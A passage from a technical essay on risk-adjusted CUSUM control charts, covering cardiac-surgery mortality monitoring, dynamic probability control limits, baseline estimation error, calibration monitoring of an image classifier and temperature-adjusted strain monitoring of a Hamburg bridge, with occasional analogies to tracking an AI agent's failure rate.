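- Survival: log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = log(1/(1 + p))

The predicted risks came from a logistic regression on the 2,218 operations of 1992 and 1993, after which 143 patients died. The fitted model was:

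log(p/(1 − p)) = −3.68 + 0.077 × Parsonnet score

The original paper prints the slope as 0.77, which must be a misprint for 0.077. With a slope of 0.77, a patient with a Parsonnet score of 50 would be almost certain to die, so a death would score 0 and a survival −0.69. The paper gives 0.26 and −0.43, which match a slope of 0.077. *Monitoring binary outcomes using risk-adjusted charts* (Gombay, Hussein and Steiner, 2011) also prints 0.077 for the same model.

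The table shows what the corrected model gives for four patients. The scores for the patients with Parsonnet scores of 0 and 50 come from the paper, and the others follow from the formulas.

| Parsonnet score | Predicted risk of death | Chart score for a death | Chart score for a survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 0.67 | −0.024 |
| 20 | 11% | 0.59 | −0.10 |
| 50 | 54% | 0.26 | −0.43 |
| 71 (the highest in the data) | 86% | 0.07 | −0.62 |

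The death of a low-risk patient is strong evidence of a problem, and about 28 similar patients must survive to cancel it. The death of a patient with a Parsonnet score of 50 is weaker evidence, and the survival of one similar patient more than cancels it.

High-risk patients still provide more evidence, on average, about whether a surgeon's performance has changed. If the odds of death have doubled, a patient with a Parsonnet score of 50 raises the sum by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.009 for a patient with a score of zero. A surgeon with riskier patients will therefore usually reach the limit after fewer operations. Similarly, if an agent's long sessions fail more often, a few of them could provide much of the evidence that its performance has changed.

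### Choosing the limit

Steiner and colleagues ran two charts, one to detect a doubling of the odds of death, with a limit of 4.5, and one to detect a halving, with a limit of −4. They plotted the second chart downwards so that both fitted on one graph. If surgery has improved, or the model overestimates risk, the upward chart becomes slow to detect a decline in performance. The downward chart helps prevent this because a signal of improvement prompts the hospital to re-estimate the model.

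They chose the limits by calculating average run lengths. They divided the range from zero to the limit into small steps and used the mix of patients to work out the probability of moving from each level to every other level after one operation. For example, 22% of the trainees' patients had a Parsonnet score of zero. In control, 0.55% of all the trainees' cases would be patients in this group who died, each moving the chart up 40 steps out of 270, and 21.45% would be patients in this group who survived, each moving it down one step. If Q is the table of these probabilities for levels below the limit, the average run lengths from all the starting levels are (I − Q)⁻¹1, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones.

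Each chart had an in-control average run length of about 9,600 patients, or one false alarm every nine years at the centre's pace. Using two charts makes false alarms more frequent. Adding the reciprocals of the run lengths, a rule of thumb in Woodall and colleagues' review, gives a false alarm on either chart about every 4,800 patients. These run lengths depend on the mix of patients, and later methods recalculate the limit as patients arrive.

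The first false alarm often comes well before the average of 9,600 patients. When Gombay and colleagues simulated the upward chart with the same limit and no change in performance, the average was 6,967 patients, but half of the runs had a false alarm within 4,824 patients and a quarter within 2,063. Their average may be lower partly because their patients differed, as they drew Parsonnet scores from all seven years rather than the first two.

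In another simulation, the odds of death doubled at patient 3,000. By then, 35% of the CUSUM charts had already given a false alarm, while the rest detected the change after an average of 183 more patients. Gombay and colleagues also tried four types of chart designed to keep the chance of a false alarm near 5% over 9,600 patients. At most 5% of each type signalled before the change, but they took about 950 to 1,080 patients to detect it. Whether the longer delay is worthwhile depends on how burdensome an unnecessary investigation is.

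### Trainees and an experienced surgeon

Steiner and colleagues used the charts to compare surgeons who treated different patients. Only 2.5% of the trainees' patients died, but the trainees had received fairly straightforward cases. The unadjusted chart signalled around March 1995 that the trainees were performing better than their peers, and the signal disappeared after risk adjustment. A hospital relying on the unadjusted chart might have asked other surgeons to copy the trainees' methods.

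By contrast, an experienced surgeon's unadjusted chart signalled just before the end of 1994 that patients were dying too often. That signal also disappeared after adjustment, because the surgeon had been operating on riskier patients.

The researchers concluded that the trainees were doing as well as expected but not better, though the evidence for "not better" is weak. The model predicted a risk of at least 2.5% for every patient, and 78% of the trainees' patients had a Parsonnet score above zero, so the expected death rate must have been higher than the actual rate of 2.5%. The adjusted chart shows only that the difference was too small to trigger a signal.

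The centre's record-keeping may explain some of this gap. If a trainee's operation ran into serious trouble, an experienced surgeon took over and the centre recorded the case under that surgeon's name. This made the trainees' results look better and the experienced surgeons' results look worse. A risk score calculated before the operation cannot correct for this. The operator of a language model agent would create the same bias by letting the agent pass failing sessions to a stronger model and crediting each result to the model that finished the session.

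The researchers also checked how much their conclusions depended on the estimated risk model. They resampled the reference operations 1,000 times, refitted the model each time and redrew the charts. For the trainees, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile stayed inside both limits. For the experienced surgeon, the top of the range briefly crossed the upper limit in mid-1995. The bottom crossed the lower limit for longer near the end of the data, so if anything, this surgeon may have been doing better than expected.

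### Observed minus expected deaths

Hospitals already had a simpler way to adjust for risk, the variable life-adjusted display. According to MASHnet's *VLAD*, researchers at University College London developed it after the surgeon Tom Treasure, who later co-wrote the CUSUM paper, asked them in the mid-1990s for help in showing surgical results over time. The display plots the running total of expected deaths minus observed deaths. A survival raises the line by the patient's predicted risk of death, p, and a death lowers it by 1 − p, so the line's height is the number of lives saved compared with the prediction.

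Poloniecki, Valencia and Littlejohns (1998), in *Cumulative risk adjusted mortality chart for detecting changes in death rate*, added limits to an equivalent chart of 3,983 heart operations at St George's Hospital in London. After each operation, they took enough of the most recent cases to include 16 expected deaths and compared them with all earlier cases. The chart crossed its limit at operation 1,651 because 27 of the last 313 patients had died.

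The comparison was repeated after every operation at a 1% significance level, so the overall chance of a false alarm, which was not calculated, was much higher than 1%. Steiner and colleagues warned that a slow decline could escape detection because the expected rate changed as new operations were added to the history.

For a fair comparison with the log-likelihood scores, Steiner and colleagues built a CUSUM from observed minus expected deaths that reset at zero and had the same in-control average run length of 9,600 patients. When the odds of death doubled, it took 485 patients on average to signal, compared with 215 for the log-likelihood scores. If every patient had the average risk of 6.6%, there would be about 28 extra deaths before the observed-minus-expected CUSUM signaled and 12 before the log-likelihood one did.

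The difference probably comes mainly from how the two sums behave when nothing is wrong. In that case, observed minus expected deaths average exactly zero, so the sum tends to drift up from its floor by chance and needs a high limit to avoid false alarms. Log-likelihood scores average slightly below zero, which keeps bringing the sum back down and allows a lower limit relative to the size of the scores.

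Another weakness of the original display is that it does not reset. A long run of good results raises a surgeon's line, and later deaths must cancel that rise before the line gets near its lower limit.

### The debate over which chart to use

O´Neill, Wigmore and Harrison (2015), in *Debate*, recommended the display to general surgeons because it is easy to build and, if they keep its limitations in mind, easy to interpret. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, replied by simulating the same four situations that O´Neill and colleagues had used. All patients in each simulation had the same predicted risk. The table shows how often each chart was beyond its limit at a given patient.

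| Situation | At patient | Display | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate of 5%, as expected | 200 | 3% | 3% |
| Expected 1%, actual 2% from the start | 25 | 8% | 1% |
| Expected 1%, actual 2% from the start | 200 | 21% | 32% |
| Expected 10%, with six deaths in a row at patients 94 to 99 | 100 | 32% | 100% |
| Expected 10%, actual 12.5% after patient 100 | 200 | 7% | 12% |

With a risk of 10%, each death adds log(2/1.1), or 0.598, to the CUSUM. Because the CUSUM cannot fall below zero, six deaths in a row bring it to at least 3.59. Even if patient 100 then survives, it falls only to 3.49, which is still above the limit of 3.4, so the chart always signals, however good the surgeon's earlier results were. On the display, the same deaths often only used up credit from those earlier results.

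When the death rate was too high from the start, however, the display detected it more often than the CUSUM in the first 50 patients. Neither method was good at detecting the small rise from 10% to 12.5%. Steiner and Woodall had designed this CUSUM for a much larger change, but designing it for the smaller one would have raised the detection rate at patient 200 only from 12% to 15%.

Not everyone agreed that the CUSUM was better. Woodall cites Rogers and colleagues, who in 2004 considered the methods equally valid and the choice a matter of personal preference. He also reports that Poloniecki and colleagues still favoured their own chart. Steiner and Woodall suggest using both methods, showing surgeons the display, which is easier to understand, while a CUSUM runs in the background to trigger signals. One of the display's inventors had recommended the same thing.

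More recent evidence comes from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. Mobini, Saati and colleagues, in *Risk Adjusted Continuous Monitoring of Postoperative Mortality After Cardiac Surgery*, compared the risk-adjusted CUSUM with quarterly ratios of observed to expected deaths for 20,927 heart surgery patients at 41 hospitals. When both methods flagged a hospital, the CUSUM did so a median of 17 days before the quarter ended, with a median of 12 operations still to come. Chen, Chidi and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Adjusted Cumulative Sum for Early Detection of Hospitals With Excess Perioperative Mortality*, also found that the CUSUM flagged hospitals well before the quarterly reports did.

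Part of this advantage comes from checking after every patient. The CUSUM also flagged more often, in 3.8% of hospital quarters compared with 1.8% for the ratios. When only the CUSUM flagged a hospital, it was responding to a median of two deaths within 22 days. Mobini and colleagues do not establish how many of these extra signals reflected a real problem, and with so few deaths, some were probably false alarms.

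### Measuring risk before the outcome

The Parsonnet score uses only information from before the operation, so nothing the surgeon does during it can change the predicted risk. If the score also used blood loss, causing heavy bleeding would raise a surgeon's predicted death rate, and some of the resulting deaths would not count against the surgeon. Final session length has the same problem for an agent, because failures can prolong a session. Context length just before an action is closer to a preoperative score.

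Even a risk score calculated before the operation can be biased if the surgeon can influence it. The Parsonnet score leaves out lung disease and the technical difficulty of the coronary arteries, though both can affect the outcome. Steiner and colleagues defend these omissions because assessing either factor depends partly on the surgeon's judgement. A surgeon could overstate them, knowingly or not, and always appear to do better than predicted.

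Generous risk scoring could hide a doubling of the odds of death. Suppose a surgeon's patients have a true risk of 10%, but the scoring records it as 18.2%, which doubles the odds. If the surgeon's performance then deteriorates until the true odds double, 18.2% of the patients will die, as predicted, and the chart will remain in control. An operator who lets an agent rate the difficulty of its own tasks could miss a decline in the same way.

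### Errors in the risk model

The model can also be wrong about how risk changes with the Parsonnet score. Steiner and colleagues assumed that each extra point raises the log odds of death by the same amount for everyone. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-adjusted monitoring of surgical performance*, analysed the same operations and found that the effect seemed to vary with age, and was especially strong in patients under 20.

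They then simulated what happens when a chart's model leaves out such a pattern. The chart took an average of 123 cases to detect a doubling of the odds with a model that allowed the effect to vary, and 177 with the simpler model. When the effect was constant, the two models performed almost equally (152 and 153 cases). The comparison slightly favours the flexible model, because Li and colleagues tuned it to detect changes quickly.

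The simple model may also overestimate risk for the safest patients. It predicts that 2.5% of those with a Parsonnet score of zero will die. At St George's, Poloniecki and colleagues recorded 7 deaths among 656 such patients, or 1.1%. They counted only deaths in hospital, so the figures are not directly comparable. But if the true risk is closer to 1%, the results of a surgeon with mostly low-risk patients could get considerably worse before deaths exceeded the number predicted.

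Risk models also become outdated. The Parsonnet score came from a hospital in New Jersey in 1989. By the mid-1990s, its published weights predicted 376 deaths at St George's, where 277 patients died. On a chart that used those predictions directly, deaths could have risen by more than a third without exceeding the predicted number. Poloniecki and colleagues avoided this problem by adjusting for the hospital's own earlier results, and Steiner and colleagues avoided it by fitting their model to local data. Woodall and colleagues recommend updating risk models periodically, because old models overestimate risk as care improves.

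Because no model includes every risk factor, Steiner and colleagues advise that an independent assessor with clinical knowledge examine the deaths behind each signal. The cause may be poor care before or after the operation rather than the surgery itself. If the assessor finds that a missing risk factor consistently explains the difference, the hospital should add it to the model. If the patients were sicker than their scores suggested, the assessor should still ask whether the surgeon recognised the risk before deciding to operate.

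## Alarm limits that follow the cases as they arrive

The surgical chart adjusts each score for the patient's risk but compares the running sum with one fixed limit, so its false alarm rate depends on the mix of patients. When the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death, a death scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) more than a survival for every patient. Low-risk patients' scores vary less because their outcomes are more predictable. When patients die at the predicted rate, the standard deviation of a score is 0.69 × √(p(1 − p)), where p is the patient's predicted risk. That is 0.11 for a patient with a Parsonnet score of 0 and 0.35 for one with a score of 50. With riskier patients, the running sum therefore varies more, and false alarms come after fewer patients.

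### The same limit in different patient groups

Jones and Steiner (2012), in *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance*, used the same 6,994 heart operations as the original surgical chart. They calculated the alarm limit that gives about one false alarm per 1,000 patients for several groups of patients. For two of the groups, they lowered or raised every patient's risk in the model. The last column shows how many patients the chart needs on average to detect a doubling of the odds of death.

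| Patients | Death rate | Limit | Patients to detect doubled odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's risk lowered | 3.5% | 2.27 | 148 |
| Parsonnet score of 20 or less | 4.6% | 2.54 | 123 |
| Original mix | 6.6% | 2.72 | 110 |
| Same risk for every patient | 6.6% | 2.85 | 98 |
| Everyone's risk raised | 12.2% | 3.15 | 81 |

A hospital that kept its limit at 2.72 would have a different false alarm rate in each group. For the original mix, limits of 2.16, 2.72 and 3.07 gave a false alarm about every 500, 1,000 and 1,500 patients, respectively. If changing the limit has a similar effect in the other groups, a limit of 2.72 would give a false alarm roughly every 1,700 patients at the lowest death rate and every 600 at the highest.

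The limit also depends on how the risks are spread, not only on their average. Two of the groups have the same 6.6% death rate, but they need different limits because the risks vary from case to case in one and are identical in the other.

Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios and found that a change in the patient mix could almost double the expected number of false alarms. Wittenberg reports fewer false alarms as the average risk score rises, whereas Jones and Steiner's limits imply more. An increase is easier to explain, because low-risk patients barely move the chart, so it takes more of them to cause a false alarm. This disagreement is a good reason to calculate the effect for the specific mix being monitored.

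A hospital could recalculate its limit for each new mix of patients, but it would have to predict that mix. *Monitoring poisson count data with probability control limits* (Shen, Zou and colleagues, 2013) describes the same difficulty with event counts from samples of varying size. Future sample sizes are often unknown, and a wrong assumption about them can make a chart behave unexpectedly.

### Simulated charts that set the limit

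Zhang and Woodall (2015), in *Dynamic probability control limits for risk‐adjusted Bernoulli CUSUM charts*, avoid the forecast by setting a new limit for each patient. They hold constant the conditional false alarm rate, which is the chance of a false alarm at the next case, given that none has occurred so far. If Sₜ is the chart's value after case t and hₜ is the limit for that case, the limits satisfy, while the process is in control:

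P(Sₜ > hₜ | no earlier signal) = α

The operator chooses α. A value of 1/1,000 gives one false alarm per 1,000 cases on average. The limits come from simulation, and Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, set out the steps:

1. Start a large number of simulated charts at zero, for instance 5,000.
2. When a case arrives, take its predicted risk, p, and draw an outcome for every simulated chart, with a probability p of failure.
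3. Score each simulated outcome and update each simulated chart, exactly as for the real one.
4. Set the limit for this case at the value that only a share α of the simulated charts exceed.
5. Signal if the real chart is above the limit.
6. Otherwise, discard the simulated charts above the limit, refill the set by drawing at random from the rest, and wait for the next case.

If the predicted risks are right and nothing has changed, the real chart behaves like one more simulated chart, so its chance of exceeding the limit is α at every case, whatever the mix of risks. The procedure discards simulated charts that have crossed the limit because the real chart has not crossed it either, or monitoring would have stopped. The procedure uses only the risks of cases that have already arrived, so if a surgeon starts taking riskier patients, the limit rises as those patients come in.

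If the false alarm rate per case, α, is constant, the number of cases until a false alarm follows a geometric distribution, like the number of rolls of a die until the first six. The chance of a false alarm within n cases is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. When α is 1/1,000, that chance is about 10% over 100 cases and 63% over 1,000. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues, 2023) describes two common ways to choose a limit: fix the average run length, or cap the chance of a false alarm over a set period. With dynamic limits, an operator can calculate either quantity from the other.

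Suppose α is 1/9,600 (about 0.01%), to match the run length of the original surgical chart, and the first three patients each have a predicted risk of 2.5%. If the first two die, the chart does not signal, because the probability of both dying is 0.06%, which is above α. If the third dies too, the chart signals, because the probability of all three dying is 0.0016%. With the fixed limit of 4.5, seven such patients would have to die in a row. As more cases arrive, the simulated charts spread out and the limit rises, then moves up and down with the predicted risks.

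When the mix of cases is stable, dynamic limits make little difference to false alarms in the long run. Gombay and colleagues simulated a fixed limit with an unchanging mix, and false alarms were almost as frequent as they would be under a constant rate with the same average.

### The cost of moving limits

Each limit depends on the few simulated charts that exceed it. In their simulation study, Franck and colleagues used 5,000 charts and an α of 0.005, so about 25 charts exceeded the limit at each step. With an α of 1/9,600, an average of about half a chart in 5,000 would exceed the limit, which is far too few to locate it. Having 25 charts above the limit would require about 240,000 charts, each with one random draw per patient.

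For one live chart, this takes much less computation than running a language model for a whole session. Studying a chart's properties takes far more, because researchers repeat the whole procedure thousands of times, so Franck and colleagues generated only one sequence of predictions, and one set of limits, for each setting they tested.

An operator with heavy traffic needs a very small α, because the number of false alarms per week grows with traffic if α stays fixed per session. At 2,000 sessions a week, allowing one false alarm a year means setting α to about 1/104,000. Leaving 25 simulated charts above the limit would then require simulating about 2.6 million. Scoring each day's sessions together would allow a daily α of 1/365, for which 10,000 simulated charts are enough, but the chart could then signal only at the end of a day.

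Because each outcome is either a failure or a success, many simulated charts have the same value, and there may be no limit that exactly a share α of them exceed. In Franck and colleagues' simulations, this made alarms slightly too infrequent. The average run lengths were between 205 and 234 time points with at least one case each, instead of the intended 200.

Dynamic limits also affect how quickly the chart detects a real change. When riskier cases arrive, the limit rises and the chart takes longer to signal than it would with the old limit, which would have given more false alarms. When safer cases arrive, the limit falls and the chart signals sooner. Detection still takes more cases in a low-risk group, as Jones and Steiner's results show.

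The method works with any statistic the operator can simulate, not just the CUSUM. *Design of adaptive EWMA control charts using the conditional false alarm rate* (2023) applies it to adaptive EWMA charts, which plot an average that gives recent cases more weight.

The simulation assumes that the outcomes of different cases are independent once their risks are known. If an outage makes 50 sessions fail together, the real chart will jump in a way that almost no simulated chart does. The resulting alarm would correctly signal that something happened, but it would not show that the agent had become worse.

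The predicted risks must also suit whoever the chart is monitoring. In the undergraduate thesis *Some Issues Using Risk-Adjusted Cumulative Sum Control Charting Procedures*, Fu (2017) points out that the limits hold for an average surgeon, while individual surgeons vary greatly. A surgeon whose results have always been slightly worse than average will have more false alarms than α implies, even if nothing changes.

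### When the baseline data are unlucky

The simulated outcomes come from the risk model, so dynamic limits are accurate only if the model's predictions are. A model fitted to a reference period that happened to have few failures will predict too little risk. A normal number of failures will then look excessive, and the chart will signal too often as long as the operator keeps that model.

Jones and Steiner measured how large this error can be. They treated the full surgical data set as the truth and drew 1,000 samples of 760 patients, each with about 50 deaths. They built a chart from each sample, aiming for an average of one false alarm every 1,000 patients. The actual average run lengths ranged from 564 to 1,420 patients. The time to detect a doubling of the odds ranged from 86 to 125 patients.

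The standard deviation of the actual run lengths fell slowly as the samples grew, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of deaths. It dropped from 132 to 57 patients with about 250 deaths per sample. Most of the error came from uncertainty about the overall death rate. With about 100 deaths per sample, the standard deviation was 89 patients, and it was still 80 when every patient had the same risk and the chart needed no adjustment.

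The number of failures in the baseline therefore matters more than the number of cases. The hypothetical operator in the first section has 37 failures a week, so collecting 100 takes less than three weeks. But only eight of the 37 occur in long sessions, so collecting 100 from long sessions would take more than 12 weeks, and the product might change in that time.

Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, argue that an operator should care about how a chart performs given the baseline data used to set it up. Average performance over all possible baselines is less relevant, because charts with too few false alarms can offset charts with too many. In one of their examples, a CUSUM of normally distributed measurements was meant to have an average run length of 100. When the charts were set up with 50 baseline measurements, more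 than a fifth of them had an average run length below 50.

Their correction uses the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. The operator treats the real baseline as the full population of cases and draws a new baseline of the same size from it, with replacement. The operator then fits a model to the new baseline and calculates both the limit this model gives and the limit it would need to perform as intended on cases from the real baseline. The gap between the two limits shows how much error one unlucky sample can cause.

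After many repetitions, the operator raises the limit far enough to cover the gap in, say, 90% of them. In symbols, the corrected limit is:

c = q(P̂; ξ̂) − p*

Here P̂ is the distribution of cases estimated from the baseline, ξ̂ is the fitted model, and q(P̂; ξ̂) is the limit required for cases from that distribution under that model. For a 90% guarantee, p* is the 10th percentile of the gap q(P̂*; ξ̂*) − q(P̂; ξ̂*), where asterisks mark estimates from resampled data. This percentile is usually negative, so subtracting it raises the limit. The algorithm's written steps use the 90th percentile, apparently by mistake, since the paper's theorem uses the 10th.

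Gandy and Kvaløy tested the correction on simulated survival data. About one person arrived per unit of time, and each person's hazard depended on two covariates. The researchers fitted a standard survival model to a baseline of 100 or 500 time units, then ran a CUSUM for an equally long period. They designed the chart to detect a 25% rise in the hazard and set its alarm limit to give a 10% chance of a false alarm during that period. They repeated this for 500 simulated baselines.

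The correction raised the share of baselines for which the chance of a false alarm was 10% or less from about 60% to about 90%, as intended. An operator who ignored estimation error would have had about a 40% chance of getting a chart that gave more false alarms than planned. The operator would not know this, because the baseline data look the same either way.

The correction slows detection, though only slightly in Gandy and Kvaløy's simulations with normally distributed data. Jones and Steiner suggest a similar correction for surgery. With about 100 baseline deaths, raising the limit from 2.71 to 2.84 kept the average run length at 1,000 or more in 95% of samples. Judging from their results for other limits, the higher limit would add about seven patients to the 110 needed to detect a doubling of the odds. That seems a small delay, at least for a baseline of this size.

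Dynamic limits reduce this problem but do not remove it. *Dynamic Probability Control Limits for Risk-Adjusted Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts* (2015), a Virginia Tech dissertation, found that estimation error affected charts with dynamic limits less than charts with a constant limit in every realistic scenario it tested.

Another option is to keep estimating the model after monitoring starts. Jones and Steiner recommend considering this when baseline data are scarce, but only with observations from periods when the process is in control. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) combines dynamic limits with a chart that scores each observation using parameters estimated only from earlier data, so an observation cannot influence the parameters used to score it.

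### Charting the calibration of an image classifier

Franck and colleagues apply dynamic limits to forecasts from a machine learning model. A model is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts. For example, when a calibrated model forecasts a 20% chance of an event, the event happens in 20% of those cases. Their chart needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, so it works without access to the model's internals.

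As in surgery, each score compares the probability of the outcome under the forecast with its probability under a specified error. The surgical chart considers only errors that multiply the odds by a constant. Franck and colleagues also allow forecasts to be too extreme or too timid. A forecast x becomes:

g(x) = δxᵞ / (δxᵞ + (1 − x)ᵞ)

If δ and γ are both 1, the forecast stays the same. Setting δ to 2 and γ to 1 doubles the odds and gives the surgical chart. Setting δ to 1 and γ to 1/2 describes an overconfident model, where the true probability is 75% when the forecast is 90%, and 25% when the forecast is 10%. On a chart designed to detect this error, if the forecast was 90%, an event scores −0.18 and a non-event scores 0.92.

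The researchers tested the chart on CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small photographs of four types of vehicle and six types of animal. A neural network gave each picture a confidence score for showing a vehicle. The scores sorted the pictures accurately but were badly calibrated. The correction that Franck and colleagues fitted turns a raw score of 99% into a probability of about 66%. Charts of the raw scores rose immediately, so the researchers monitored the corrected probabilities.

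To create concept drift, they removed all birds and aeroplanes from the pictures they used to train the network and correct its scores. The first 3,500 pictures in the monitoring period had none either. From picture 3,501, half of the pictures showed one or the other. The chart, designed for overconfidence and with α at 1/100,000, gave no signal during the first 3,500 pictures. It signalled at picture 3,533, 33 pictures into the changed period, after about 16 pictures of the new types.

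In a comparison run, the network had trained on all ten types, and the chart did not signal during 7,500 pictures. This is weak evidence about the false alarm rate, since a chart with this α would go that long without a signal about 93% of the time. The limits were also imprecise because Franck and colleagues used 100,000 simulated charts, of which only about one was above the limit at each step.

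Detection was fast partly because the test introduced the new types suddenly and in large numbers. Franck and colleagues expect slower detection if new types appear only occasionally. If one picture in 20 had shown a bird or an aeroplane, it would have taken about 320 pictures to reach 16 such cases, and the well-calibrated pictures in between would have tended to bring the chart's value back down.

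The result also depended on which error the chart was designed to detect. Charts for overconfidence or too many vehicles detected the change, while those for underconfidence or too few vehicles missed it. An operator who doesn't know which error to expect can run all four charts, but the false alarm rate could be up to four times as high.

This test changed the kinds of pictures but not how they were classified (an aeroplane was always a vehicle), which is covariate shift by the definitions in the first section. But the chart's only covariate was the forecast, and pictures with the same forecast now had different outcomes than before, so the change looked like concept shift on the chart. A chart of agent failures that adjusts only for session length would react the same way if customers brought a new type of long task that fails more often than other sessions of that length.

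After a signal, Franck and colleagues advise finding out why the forecasts stopped matching the outcomes before fitting a new correction to recent data, even though refitting is the quickest remedy. The cause might be a new version of the model, different conditions in the field, or types of object that the model has never seen.

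## A bridge in Hamburg: when temperature changes the spread as well as the mean

The surgical charts track yes-or-no outcomes, for which the predicted risk p also determines the variance, p(1 − p). Many other measurements, such as an agent's response time or the strain in a bridge, are continuous, and their average does not determine how much they vary. Engineers who use sensors to look for damage in bridges have to correct for the weather. *Structural Health Monitoring with Functional Data* (2024) points out that low temperatures can produce readings that would indicate damage on a mild day. Temperature also changes how much the readings vary and how strongly readings from different sensors are correlated.

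### Sandbags in place of damage

The Vahrendorfer Stadtweg bridge carries farm traffic and a footpath over the A7 motorway south of Hamburg. It is a concrete bridge from 1972 with a main span of 50 metres. Researchers could not damage a bridge in daily use, so they loaded it with bags of sand instead. From 22 February 2024, the middle of the bridge carried 680 kg, then 1,420 kg, then 2,160 kg, for ten days each.

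*Data Set of Load Tests and Structural Health Monitoring* (Köhncke, Mendler and colleagues, 2024) puts these loads at 0.04% to 0.13% of the bridge's mass, which is about 1,670 tonnes. Temperature had a far larger effect. An expansion joint at the eastern end moved 0.40 mm for each degree that the concrete warmed. A 21-tonne truck parked on the bridge moved the eastern joints by 0.004 mm, a hundredth as much. Expansion joints are designed to absorb thermal movement, so the ratio would differ for other sensors.

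In *Feature Reconstruction and Monitoring of Load Test Data Under Varying Environmental Conditions*, Neumann, Mendler and colleagues (2026) tried to detect the sandbags with six strain sensors, which measure how much the material stretches or shortens relative to its length. They averaged the readings over each hour and measured temperature with one sensor inside the concrete. The reference period ran from July 2023 to 17 February 2024.

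### Three ways to remove the effect of temperature

One common way to correct for temperature without measuring it is principal component analysis, which replaces the six readings with six uncorrelated combinations, or components, ordered by how much of the variation each accounts for. Because temperature affects all the sensors, engineers often assume that the first component mostly reflects temperature, so they drop it and rebuild the readings from the other five. This can leave temperature effects in the rebuilt readings. On a test bridge in Munich, Neumann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Confounder-adjusted Covariances of System Outputs and Applications to Structural Health Monitoring*, found that the second, third and fourth components also changed with temperature. Dropping more components might remove these effects, but it could also remove signs of damage.

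Another method is to fit a curve of each sensor's expected reading at each temperature and subtract the expected reading from the actual one. This resembles adjusting an agent's expected response time for session length. It corrects the mean but leaves the spread unchanged.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor's readings have a standard deviation of 3 units in cold weather and 1 unit in mild weather. A reading 6 units above its expected value is then 2 standard deviations out on a cold day, which is fairly ordinary, but 6 on a mild day, which almost certainly means that something has changed. A chart that assumed a standard deviation of 2 units all year would put the reading at 3 standard deviations on both days, overstating how unusual it is in cold weather and understating it in mild weather.

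Correlation matters in the same way. Suppose the readings from two sensors are jointly normal, and each is one standard deviation from its expected value, in opposite directions. If the sensors vary independently, a pair of readings at least this unusual occurs 37% of the time. If their correlation is 0.9, they usually move together, and a pair at least this unusual occurs about once in 22,000 pairs.

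Neumann and colleagues' own method, which they call conditional, therefore adjusts the mean, the variances and the correlations for temperature.

### Estimating the spread at each temperature

A covariance matrix is a table with each sensor's variance on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of sensors elsewhere. The conditional method estimates a separate matrix for every temperature z:

Σ̂(z) = Σᵢ K_h(zᵢ − z) · [xᵢ − m̂(zᵢ)][xᵢ − m̂(zᵢ)]ᵀ / Σᵢ K_h(zᵢ − z)

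Here xᵢ is the list of six readings in hour i of the reference period, zᵢ is the temperature in that hour, and m̂(zᵢ) is the list of readings expected at that temperature. Multiplying the two brackets gives the pairwise products of the sensors' deviations from the expected readings. The formula averages these products over all hours, and the kernel, K_h, gives the most weight to hours when the temperature was close to z.

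The bandwidth, h, controls how quickly an hour's weight falls as its temperature moves away from z. With a bell-shaped kernel and a bandwidth of 1.2 °C, an hour whose temperature is 1.2 °C from z gets 61% of the full weight, and one 2.4 °C away gets 14%. With a narrow bandwidth, each estimate depends on few hours and is therefore erratic, while a wide bandwidth smooths out real differences between temperatures.

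Neumann and colleagues then find the principal components of the matrix for each hour's temperature and compute standardised scores:

sᵢ = (xᵢ − m̂(zᵢ))ᵀ A(zᵢ) Λ(zᵢ)^(−1/2)

The columns of A are the components at that temperature, and Λ holds their variances. With a single sensor, the score is the deviation divided by the standard deviation at that temperature, as in the invented example. With six sensors, the method first converts the deviations into uncorrelated combinations. If the estimates are right, the scores have mean zero, variance one and no correlation at every temperature.

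The last step converts the scores back into strain, so that engineers can interpret them physically. It uses one set of components for all temperatures, because temperature-specific components would put the effect of temperature back in. Variances and correlations then stayed nearly constant across temperatures. With mean subtraction alone, they varied as much as in the raw data. Dropping the first component helped a little with the variances but hardly at all with the correlations.

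### One chart for six sensors

Six separate charts would give more false alarms than one and would ignore the correlations. The researchers used a multivariate exponentially weighted moving average chart, which keeps a running average of all six adjusted readings:

ωᵢ = (1 − κ)ωᵢ₋₁ + κx̃ᵢ

x̃ᵢ is the list of adjusted readings in hour i, and κ (kappa) is the smoothing parameter. With κ at 0.2, the latest hour gets 20% of the weight, the hour before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. A small κ helps the chart detect small, lasting changes. With κ at 1, the chart has no memory. The chart signals when the squared distance between this average and its reference value, measured in standard deviations and allowing for correlation, exceeds a limit.

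Readings from consecutive hours on a bridge resemble each other. In *Covariate-Adjusted Functional Data Analysis for Structural Health Monitoring*, Wittenberg, Mendler and colleagues (2024) warn that a chart with memory gives many more false alarms if its limit assumes independent readings. Neumann and colleagues therefore set their limits by resampling whole days. They give the intended average run length as 720 hours in one part of their paper and 1,000 in another.

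The table shows the number of false alarms and the share of loaded hours in which each chart was above its limit.

| κ | First component dropped: false alarms | Detected | Mean subtracted: false alarms | Detected | Conditional: false alarms | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 0% | 9 | 0% | 12 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 9 | 0% | 11 | 0% | 6 | 87.4% |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0% | 15 | 0% | 6 | 75.7% |
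| 1.0 | 85 | 0% | 92 | 0% | 21 | 64.1% |

The gap in detection is large at every setting. With the other two treatments, even 2,160 kg never pushed the chart over its limit.

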